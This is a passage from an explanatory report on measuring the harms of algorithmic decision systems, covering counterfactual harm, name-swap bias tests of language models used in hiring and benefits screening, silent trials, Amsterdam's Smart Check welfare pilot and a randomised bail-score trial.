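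Even the group totals do not show whether the system and the caseworkers would wrongly investigate the same people. The system's 160 people in group B could include all 120 of the caseworkers' or none of them, so it could newly harm between 40 and 160 people. In group A, it could newly harm anywhere from 0 to 360. Across both groups, between 40 and 520 people would face a needless investigation that caseworkers would have spared them. The city can replace this range with an exact count by running the system on files that caseworkers have already handled and comparing the two lists, provided it knows which applications really contained errors.

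An estimate of harm should compare the system with what the organisation would do without it, which may differ from what it did last year. Liu and colleagues call this the "bureaucratic counterfactual", a term they take from Johnson and Zhang. Pretrial detention in New Jersey has fallen by 67 percent since judges began using a risk score in bail decisions in 2017. But Liu and colleagues warn that such successes are hard to separate from the effects of wider reforms by prosecutors, which might have reduced detention without a score.

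### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparison for each individual into a formal definition. It builds on a standard philosophical account, in which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. For an action that led to outcome y, the harm is

h = Σ P(y\*) × max{0, U(y\*) − U(y)},

where y\* is an outcome the person might have had under a default action, P(y\*) is its probability given what actually happened, and U measures how good an outcome is for that person. The "max" sets the harm to zero whenever the default would have been no better, so a benefit to one person cannot cancel a harm to another.

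Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Either way, 80 percent survive. But Treatment 1 saves 30 percent of patients and harms nobody, while Treatment 2 saves 40 percent and kills 10 percent who would have lived without it. Anyone who looks only at survival will be indifferent between the two, but the researchers say doctors systematically prefer the first.

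One proposed method subtracts a multiple of the expected harm from the usual measure of benefit. In a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole based on trial data, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 percent and benefit by only 2 percent.

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. In a trial of either treatment against no treatment, 80 percent of patients would survive with it and 50 percent without it. From that result alone, the share of patients killed by the treatment who would otherwise have lived could be anywhere from zero to 20 percent. The example gives a single answer only because it specifies how each treatment works. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit when the mechanism is unknown. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) shows that an extra assumption can yield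 an exact figure for software that advises human experts, but that no experiment can verify the assumption.

The invented city has part of this problem. It knows which households the caseworkers and the system would each investigate, but not whether a household that missed the rent after an investigation would have paid without one.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, object to a simpler version of the definition, which counts how many people are harmed but ignores how badly. In their hypothetical tuberculosis example, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. Similarly, an agency that replaced its system twice, each time checking only that the new system didn't harm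 more people than it helped, could end up with a worse system than it started with. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average outcomes, which always gives a consistent ranking.

Averages are also easier to estimate, so they are the sensible basis for a forecast before launch. But *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an average can improve while many people end up worse off. The city should therefore report averages by group and the number of people who would be newly at risk of being wrongly investigated.

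### Putting a number on severity

| Source | Method | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Link past investigations to rent arrears, evictions or hospital visits | Harms that no agency records, and people who gave up their claims |
| Surveys | Ask affected people to rank consequences, or what they would give up to avoid them | People who do not reply, and effects that appear later |
| Costs | Add up fees, lost wages and hours | Fear, humiliation and loss of trust |
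| Rights-based ratings | Have a panel judge how grave each consequence is and whether anyone can put it right | How much worse one rating is than the next |

Measuring harms in money puts them in a common unit, but it can undervalue harm to poor people. If a day off work costs one applicant $80 and another $200, the first loss counts for less, even though that applicant may find it harder to bear. An analyst can give more weight to losses for people on low incomes, but choosing the weight is a value judgement.

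Ratings cover harms that have no price, but turning them into numbers causes problems. Coding "moderate" as 2 and "severe" as 4 assumes that one severe harm equals two moderate ones, which the panel may never have considered. The United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights include the number of people affected in severity, so multiplying such a rating by N would count those people twice. The severity scales in official assessment forms have similar problems.

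The analyst must also decide whose harms to include. Wilms and Heitz point out that common error metrics treat a decision as equally good or bad for everyone who receives it. Their approach instead allows a separate value for each combination of decision and true outcome. For example, a medical treatment may help a patient who has the disease but cause only side effects in one who does not. In the city, this would mean assigning a severity to the 720 correct flags too, since some of those applicants made honest mistakes and now face repayment demands.

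People will disagree about how severe each harm is, so the city should publish the number of missed payments in each group before it applies any weights. It can then state the weight that would reverse its conclusion, such as the 1.8 above. Group B's applicants can judge better than the analyst whether a missed payment is that much worse for them.

### Which harms researchers measure

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 257 computing papers that proposed ways to check whether AI systems meet ethical principles. It found 791 measures and sorted them by the main type of harm each relates to.

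| Type of harm | Measures | Share | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 231 | 29.2% | Privacy, loss of control, wellbeing |
| Social system | 205 | 25.9% | Explanations of the system, energy use |
| Allocative | 198 | 25.0% | Unequal decisions or errors |
| Representational | 104 | 13.1% | Stereotypes, missing groups |
| Quality of service | 53 | 6.7% | Worse performance for some groups |

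The totals make coverage look broader than it is. All the measures of social system harm concern either people's access to information, including explanations, or the environment. The review found no measures of cultural, political or socio-economic harm, or of violence that technology makes easier. A city that wanted to know whether its system was deepening poverty in a neighbourhood would find plenty of published ways to compare error rates, but none in this collection for measuring the system's effect on poverty.

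Most of the measures apply to a model or its output rather than to the people it affects. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to harm users experienced. Only 27 percent of the measures came with a criterion for interpreting the result. Their search covered computing papers published up to 2023, so it would have missed much of what social scientists know about debt, eviction or benefit sanctions. That research is probably a better source for P(c) and S(c) than the literature on AI ethics.

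### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

The comparison with caseworkers leaves out other systems the city could have built. Models with similar overall accuracy often make mistakes about different people, so one of them may do less harm to group B with little loss of accuracy. Whether such a model exists can decide a discrimination case, since courts may ask, as Wilms and Heitz note, whether the decision-maker could have achieved its goal with less inequality.

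To search for such an alternative, the city first sets a minimum level of usefulness, say 690 errors found in 1,240 investigations. It then trains many candidate models with different inputs, target outcomes and methods, discards those below the minimum, and compares the harm the rest would cause each group. It tests the model it chooses on fresh applications, because the best result among many candidates is usually due partly to luck.

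Obermeyer and colleagues published a comparison of this kind, using models trained on different outcomes. Predicting avoidable spending instead of total spending raised the Black share of the highest-risk group from 14.1 to 21.0 percent, but that group accounted for a smaller share of all spending. An insurer might regard that as a loss. For a hospital looking for sick patients, the new model was more useful as well as less unequal, because its highest-risk group had a larger share of all chronic conditions. The result of a search for a less unequal model therefore depends on how the organisation defines usefulness.

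The choice also depends on whether the city compares wrong investigations or harm. The option that equalises the two groups' false positive rates finds 699 errors, which meets the minimum. It raises wrong investigations from 520 to about 540, but the number of households that miss rent falls from 84 to about 74, because fewer of the people wrongly investigated lack savings. An analyst who counted only wrong investigations would reject this option. Its separate thresholds for the two groups may be unlawful, so the city would look for a single rule that produces similar results.

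A failed search doesn't prove that no alternative exists, since the developers may have tried only one family of models. The frontier that Wilms and Heitz describe covers every possible rule. Developers can calculate it without testing every rule, but they need good estimates of how risk is distributed within each group.

### How a decision changes later decisions

So far, the estimates cover a single year and assume that applicants stay the same. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, used lending to show how a rule meant to help a group can leave it worse off. Their model works in four steps:

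1. Each applicant has a credit score, which gives a probability ρ of repaying.
2. The bank sets a threshold and lends to everyone above it.
3. A borrower who repays gains 75 points, and one who defaults loses 150. The expected change is 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ), which is positive only if ρ is above two-thirds. Rejected applicants' scores stay the same.
4. Adding up these changes and dividing by the size of the group gives the change in its average score.

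If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank loses money on applicants with less than an 80 percent chance of repaying. It therefore turns away applicants between 67 and 80 percent, whose scores would rise on average if they got loans. Lending to them would help the group, but loans to people below 67 percent lower their expected scores, and enough of those loans will outweigh the gains. For example, if 100 borrowers with an 80 percent chance of repaying gain 30 points each on average and 100 with a 50 percent chance lose 37.5 each, the group loses 750 points in all.

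The researchers simulated lending using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, requiring it to lend to Black and white applicants at equal rates lowered Black applicants' average score, but requiring equal rates only among people who would repay did not. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, neither requirement lowered the average, because the bank started with a much stricter credit score threshold. If the bank's data underestimate a disadvantaged group's ability to repay, the bank lends to too few of its members, and fairness rules are more likely to help.

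*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) found that giving fairness more weight can also benefit the lender over time, because an applicant just below the bank's threshold who gets a loan and repays it becomes a better customer next time. In its simulations on similar data, when a policy gave fairness only a small weight, some policy that gave it more weight did better for the lender, for fairness or for both, and worse for neither. But a lender's gain does not always mean that borrowers gained. If the lender measures its loss by counting classification errors, defaults can reduce that loss, because they lower borrowers' scores and make those borrowers easier to classify.

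Both models fit performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 for predictions that alter what they predict. An ordinary test measures a model θ on existing records, D, but the model's performance after launch depends on D(θ), the population once the model is in use. As Valdrighi and colleagues explain, an organisation observes D(θ) only after deployment. Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining on new data eventually produces a model that suits the population that results from its use, if people's behaviour responds weakly enough to changes in the model. However, that model need not be the best one available.

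Suppose that 400 error-free applicants in group B of the invented city stop claiming because they fear an investigation. The false positive rate stays at 10 percent, but wrong flags fall from 160 to 120, and the number of households that miss rent because of an investigation falls from 48 to 36. The city's estimate of harm would therefore fall, even though 400 people had given up money they were entitled to.

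### What the models can forecast

These models support conditional forecasts. If a default lowers a borrower's credit score by twice as much as a repayment raises it, then lending to people with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying will lower their scores on average. Analysts can also use the models to compare policies under the same assumptions and find which assumption would change the ranking. The models cannot predict how many households will be in debt in five years. Liu, Dean and colleagues limited their analysis to one round of decisions partly because, over longer periods, changes in the wider economy may matter more than the lending rule.

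| Input | What the city can know before launch |
|---|---|
| Whom the system would flag | Known, from running it on past applications |
| Which flags would be wrong | Known only as well as the labels |
| How often an investigation causes missed rent | Estimated from past investigations, if the new procedure resembles the old one |
| How staff will use the flags | Largely unknown without a trial |
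| How many people will stop claiming | Unknown, though a survey may give warning |
| How this year's decisions will affect next year's applicants | Unknown |

The city can still calculate how large an unknown effect would have to be to matter. Compared with caseworkers, the system prevents 10 missed rent payments a year. If losing a benefit is at least as bad as missing the rent once, the gain disappears when 10 more people a year give up valid claims than under the caseworkers. That is one applicant in a thousand, and few surveys could rule out a change that small.

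## Paired tests of language models that screen people

Most of the tests described so far need past cases with known outcomes. A city that builds its own scoring model has the cases it trained the model on. But an organisation can also give a general-purpose language model an instruction such as "decide whether to interview this candidate" and start sending it documents. The model's maker trained it mainly on general text, so it comes with no record of hiring or benefit decisions to check. The organisation's own hiring records may not be an adequate substitute, because they suffer from selective labels. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness depends on how a model is used, which its maker may not foresee, so the organisations that deploy it should test it in their own setting.

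In a paired test, the tester submits the same case twice, changing only a signal of group membership such as the name, and compares the two answers. They should match, even if the tester does not know the right answer. Social scientists have long tested employers this way. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an American experiment with more than 83,000 job applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

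*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) describes an early, broad test of a language model by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers had a model write 70 decision questions, on subjects from job offers to public housing and welfare benefits, then filled in different ages, sexes and races to make 9,450 prompts. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, favoured women, non-binary people and people of colour over white men, and was less favourable to people over 60. Adding a statement that discrimination was illegal removed most of the difference. The prompts described each person in a paragraph, and the researchers warned that results might differ with longer documents.

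### Setting up the test

1. Draw cases like those the system will handle. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used 6,006 real American job adverts and built candidates to suit them.
2. Choose the signals, and use many of them so that one unusual name cannot drive the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 40 first names for each combination of four ethnic groups and two sexes. Men and women in the same ethnic group shared surnames, so only the first name signalled sex.
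3. Fix the instructions, the dated version of the model and its settings, and make them the ones planned for launch.
4. Submit some identical cases more than once. A language model can answer the same request differently, even with its randomness setting at zero.
5. Analyse the pairs in which the decision changes.

Suppose the invented city wants a language model to read benefit applications and flag some for investigation. Staff take 1,000 old applications and submit each one to the model twice, once under a name typical of group A and once under a name typical of group B.

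| | Flagged under the B name | Not flagged under the B name |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged under the A name | 85 | 40 |
| Not flagged under the A name | 60 | 815 |

In 900 pairs the name made no difference. Of the other 100, 60 switched in favour of group A and 40 in favour of group B. The model flagged 14.5 percent of applications under B names and 12.5 percent under A names, a net gap of 2 points. McNemar's test compares the 60–40 split with the even split that would be expected if neither group had an advantage:

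χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4,

where b and c are the two counts of changed pairs. This gives a p-value of about 0.05. Gao and colleagues use a more cautious version, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. Here that gives 3.61 and a p-value of 0.057, so the evidence is borderline. The 95 percent interval for the gap runs from just above 0 to about 4 points. If the gap really is 2 points, about 40 of group B's 2,000 applicants a year would face an extra investigation because of their names.

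If 70 answers in 1,000 change when staff resubmit identical applications, randomness accounts for most of the 100 changed answers. Randomness changes answers in both directions about equally, so it does not create a gap, but it makes a real one harder to detect. Running each version several times and averaging the answers reduces the problem. If the city makes four pairs from each of 250 applications, it also has less evidence than 1,000 independent pairs would provide, because pairs from the same application tend to give similar results. Gao and colleagues made four pairs per advert and allowed for this by resampling whole adverts when they calculated their confidence intervals.

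### Results from 14 models

Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates with distinctively Black and white names, and asked for a yes or no to a phone interview. Five of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Released | Pairs favouring the white name | Pairs favouring the Black name | Net gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | 2.12 points, white |
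| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | 0.61 points, Black |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 points, Black |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | Not significant |

GPT-oss-120b had almost no net gap between groups, yet its answer changed in nearly 12 percent of pairs. An applicant might reasonably object to those changes even if they cancel out.

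None of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that developers' later training may have caused it. However, their older generation consists of one model. Claude 2, also from 2023, already favoured Black people in Tamkin and colleagues' test when the prompt stated their race.

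### What realistic context changes

A model can pass a simple paired test and fail a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started from a set-up in which earlier researchers had found little bias. They gave models 111 real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names, and told the models not to discriminate. Averaged over four wordings of that instruction, gaps in interview rates stayed at about 2 percentage points or less.

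The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and text from its public careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Wherever biases appeared in the realistic settings, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, by up to 12 points. Deleting the diversity language from Meta's page, which the researchers suspected was the cause, made little difference.

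The three commercial models' racial gap disappeared when they had to give reasons before answering. It returned when the researchers added an instruction to accept only about the top 10 percent of candidates. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this part because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

Acceptance rates may be part of the explanation. In the simple test, the four open models accepted 86 to 95 percent of candidates, which left little room to favor anyone. In the realistic test, they accepted 40 to 83 percent, so more candidates were probably near the borderline, where a small preference can change the decision. A tester should therefore make the model as selective as it will be in use.

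Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but none of its explanations mentioned race or sex, so reading them would not have exposed the bias. In one pair, it described a government IT career as transferable experience for a Black woman and as a drawback for a white man. Deleting names would not have been enough to remove the bias, because gaps also appeared when the only signal was membership of a historically Black college's alumni network. Karvonen and Marks cut the gaps in the open models to below 2.5 points by altering the models' internal representations of race and sex, which requires access to a model's internals.

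Their test was still simpler than real hiring. It covered one occupation and typically left out detailed job descriptions, so an employer's own prompt could produce yet another result.

### Why experiments find opposite biases

Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary, acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent. This seems to contradict the yes-or-no tests. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini advanced women more often than men, by 1.85 percentage points, but as an ordinary recruiter here, its average estimate was $899 higher for the male versions.

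Unlike Gao and colleagues, who changed only the name, Keita and colleagues also changed the title, the pronouns and some descriptive words, so a man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager". They measured these effects separately on 300 of the résumés. For GPT-4o-mini, the male-coded words raised the estimate by 1.0 to 1.5 percent, while a male name, title and pronouns had no detectable effect. Much of the apparent contradiction between the experiments for this model therefore comes from the wording.

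DeepSeek, acting as an ordinary recruiter, estimated salaries about 1.5 percent higher when otherwise identical descriptions used male names, titles and pronouns. In the other experiment, a DeepSeek model advanced women more often than men, by 2.1 points. The experiments may have used different versions of DeepSeek, but a single model could also select women for interviews more often and still estimate higher salaries for men. An employer that uses a model for both decisions needs to test both.

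Results can also depend on whether a prompt states a characteristic or only hints at it. GPT-3.5 favoured white and male names in Gao and colleagues' test. It favoured African Americans and women when prompts stated race and gender directly, according to *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), which used a different set of yes-or-no decisions in English and Dutch. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes another experiment, JobFair, which used real résumés and found bias against men in seven of ten models. The paper suggests that the direction of bias may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in job adverts.

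These experiments differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot isolate one cause. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) held the questions constant in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. Using 14.8 million prompts, they asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice, and signalled the user's race by first name, dialect, earlier conversation or an explicit label. Answers to Black and white users differed little on average when names signalled race, but often differed when dialect or labels did. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, even the direction of the difference depended on the signal. Changing the type of signal altered the answers more than changing the race did. The invented city should therefore use the signals its applications contain, which include names, addresses and ways of writing but rarely a statement of ethnicity.

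### Advice about eligibility

People who ask a chatbot about benefits may not give their names, but their writing can still suggest characteristics such as gender. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real chatbot conversations from 1,396 people who had reported their own characteristics. They placed each conversation before a fixed set of questions, some of which gave all the facts needed to decide whether the user qualified for an American benefit. Llama 3 and Qwen3 were less likely to answer that the user was eligible when the user was a woman or non-binary than when the user was a man, although the facts were the same.

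This comparison is looser than a paired test, because the conversations differed in topic as well as style, and some users may have stated their identity. The researchers also measured whether the answers were consistent, not whether they were correct, so the result does not show how many eligible people would have received wrong advice. That number would be hard to find afterwards, since someone wrongly told they don't qualify may never apply.

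### Whether benchmark scores predict bias in use

Developers publish bias scores from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and buying a model with a good score would be much cheaper than running paired tests. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such scores predict bias in realistic tasks. Its short, artificial tests included asking who "she" refers to in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. For the realistic tasks, seven models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for English learners. The researchers applied the same measures of gender stereotyping to both kinds of test.

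The middle-sized of three Llama 2 models scored as the least biased on all the artificial tests. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. The realistic tasks also gave conflicting results, so a good result in one use is weak evidence about another. The study was small, covered only gender and occupation, and did not involve decisions about real or imagined applicants.

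In a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks supposedly measuring the same aspect of safety often ranked the models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotyping, matched models' rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. A higher BBQ score may mean mainly that a model reasons better, yet it is often the only bias score that developers publish with a new commercial model. Neither study compared benchmark scores with hiring or benefit decisions, but together they give a buyer little reason to accept a score in place of a test on the buyer's own cases.

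### What a paired test misses

Keita and colleagues note that a name conveys education, income and citizenship as well as ethnicity. It can also suggest age, because first names go in and out of fashion. A gap in results between two sets of names could therefore partly be a response to class. The city can reduce this problem by matching names on typical birth year and parents' education, where such data exist. An applicant with the disfavoured name is treated worse whatever the cause, but the cause matters when the city estimates total harm, because members of the same group with less distinctive names may be treated differently.

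More seriously, paired tests miss cases where identical treatment has unequal effects. Suppose the model flags every application without a payslip, and payslips are missing from 10 percent of group A's applications and 30 percent of group B's. Changing the name never changes the answer, so the paired test shows no difference, even though the model flags group B three times as often. The city can detect this disparity only by running the model on real applications from both groups and comparing the flag rates.

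Results can also go out of date quickly. In the same test, successive OpenAI models went from favouring white names to favouring Black names to showing no significant gap within three years. Keita and colleagues had to leave GPT-3.5 out of their follow-up on names and wording because it had been retired. The city should keep enough pairs to detect the smallest gap it cares about, and rerun them whenever the model or the instructions change.

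## Silent trials, pilots and randomised trials before launch

Paired tests and tests on old records leave out the people who will use the system, and they assume that future cases will resemble the test cases. After launch, the applicants may differ, the data may arrive in another format, and staff may ignore the output or trust it too much. An organisation can look for these problems in stages before a full launch.

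| Test | What it adds | Whom it exposes to harm | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out records (old cases kept back from training) | Error rates by group on cases like the training data | Nobody directly | The system misses a limit set in advance |
| Silent trial | Error rates, number of flags and technical faults on current cases | Nobody through the output, though finding the right answers may burden people | Results fall well short of the earlier test |
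| Limited pilot | How staff use the output, and its first effects on people | Everyone in the pilot | Wrong flags reach a set number |
| Randomised trial | The difference the system makes to decisions and outcomes | Whichever group turns out to have the worse procedure | One group is clearly worse off |

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines a silent trial as one in which a system runs in its intended setting without affecting anyone's care. A pilot uses the system's output on a limited scale. A randomised trial assigns the system to cases at random, so the cases with and without it should otherwise differ only by chance.

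### Silent trials in medicine

A silent trial at a Toronto children's hospital found a fault that the developers' first test had missed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts from kidney ultrasound images which infants will need surgery for a blockage. On held-out images its AUC was 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. From August to December 2020, researchers ran it on new patients while doctors, who could not see the predictions, treated them as usual. The AUC fell to 0.50, and at the chosen threshold the model labelled every kidney as blocked.

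The new patients were younger, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right, so the team first added age and kidney side to the model. That barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. The team then retrained the model on both sets and ran a second silent trial on fresh cases, where the AUC reached 0.91.

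They also compared subgroups in the second trial. The model detected 97 percent of the blocked kidneys in boys and all six in girls. The Wilson interval for six out of six runs from 61 to 100 percent, so the trial gives little assurance that the model works well for girls.

Hospitals can often find out whether a prediction was right by waiting. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent test at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months. But a benefits agency has to investigate to find out whether a flag was right. In a three-month silent trial, the invented city's system would score about 2,500 applications and flag about 310. Staff would have to examine those 310 and a random sample of the rest, which might involve contacting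 some applicants who had made no mistake. The city could count the flags without investigating anyone, so it would quickly learn whether the system flagged far more people than expected.

A silent trial cannot show what staff will do with the system's output. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that once predictions trigger action, they become part of an intervention, and the question is then whether the whole procedure improves outcomes. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review led by its researchers found no clear guidelines for silent trials and large differences in how hospitals run them and what they measure.

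### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its welfare model, Smart Check, more thoroughly than most public agencies do, but the pilot still produced an unexpected result. Smart Check was meant to replace the first review of welfare applications, in which caseworkers decide which ones to pass to investigators. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It released the code and documents on request, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the results.

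The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefit claims, assets and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcode. Applications that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

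Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The original model produced these figures:

| Metric | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged share of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |

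Three of the four metrics were worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the false discovery rate was worse for Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the wrongly flagged share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It argued that the false discovery rate was mainly about efficiency.

The chosen metric understated the disparity for people whose applications did not deserve investigation. Among all applicants, non-Dutch people were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch people to be wrongly flagged, but among those who did not deserve investigation, they were 1.7 times as likely. The ratios differ because, by the table's figures, about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data deserved investigation, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch ones.

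The model also wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. The city measured its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do before a launch, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The city reweighted the training data to correct the model. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among the other cases. Characteristics common among non-Western applicants then counted less as signs that a case was worth investigating, even though nationality was not an input.

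The gap in the share of applicants wrongly flagged almost disappeared, but the gap in the false discovery rate grew. The gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents and other applicants also grew. The city had tried to correct only the disparity by nationality. Its internal tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register listed fairer treatment and better selection as advantages of the new approach.

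### The 2023 pilot

In the pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. The disparities reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. The number of investigations rose, although it was supposed to fall, and the share that proved justified was barely different from the share for caseworkers.

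Accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August 2023 and that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Algorithm Register says it ran from April to July and that an enforcement officer checked each flag before a full investigation began. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application alongside the model, which would have let the city compare the two directly.

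The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months to refine the system, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, although it had measured their bias and had not corrected it.

### What is known about the cause

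Investigations probably rose because, as Lighthouse Reports suggests, the 0.56 threshold was too low for a population with far fewer problem cases than the training data. For example, the original model flagged 44 percent of Dutch applicants who deserved investigation and 26 percent of those who did not. When 47 percent of applicants deserve investigation, about 60 percent of such flags are right, but if only 5 percent did and the same rates held, about 8 percent would be right. The pilot's results were not that bad, probably because ordinary applicants look less suspicious than people whom staff have already picked out. Running the model silently on every incoming application for a few weeks should have exposed the excess flags, and the city could then have raised the threshold.

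The reversal is harder to explain, and the published account does not establish its cause. The reweighting may have suited the old applications but overcorrected on new ones. The applicants may have changed, or the staff who judged the flagged cases may have applied the label differently.

Chance may also have contributed. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, the 95 percent interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points. If both rates were twice as high, the interval would just exclude zero. The Toronto team's first explanation was also plausible, but it proved wrong when they tested it.

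After changing their model, the Toronto researchers tested it on new cases in a second silent trial. Amsterdam seems to have skipped this step. The pilot appears to have been the first test of its reweighted model on new cases, and by then the flags had consequences. The city could also have randomly assigned half of the pilot applications to caseworkers. That would have exposed half as many people to the model and shown whether the caseworkers' errors changed over the same period.

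The journalists' figures also have limits. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers but could not check them against the records. The city failed to reproduce its original split between training and test data, and the figures it returned for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. Both sets of figures supported the same overall findings.

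### Showing judges a risk score at random

Randomised trials can measure whether a score improves the decisions of the people who see it. The most detailed example comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a court official decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond (a written promise to return to court). The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

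Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe the design. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received the PSA only if the number was even. The researchers' interim data cover 1,891 people:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
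| Signature bond, then no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Any new crime | 264 (28.0%) | 259 (27.3%) |

Nobody knows how many of the people who received cash bail would have committed no crime without it. This is the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that randomisation gets round it when the aim is to compare the groups with and without the score. The share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of those people received either a signature bond, which is recorded in the data, or needless cash bail. In the table, the share who received a signature bond and committed no new crime is 0.7 points higher with the score, so the share who received needless cash bail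 must be 0.7 points lower. Mistaken signature bonds also fell, by 1.1 points. Both changes are well within the range of chance, and the researchers' fuller analysis also found no significant improvement.

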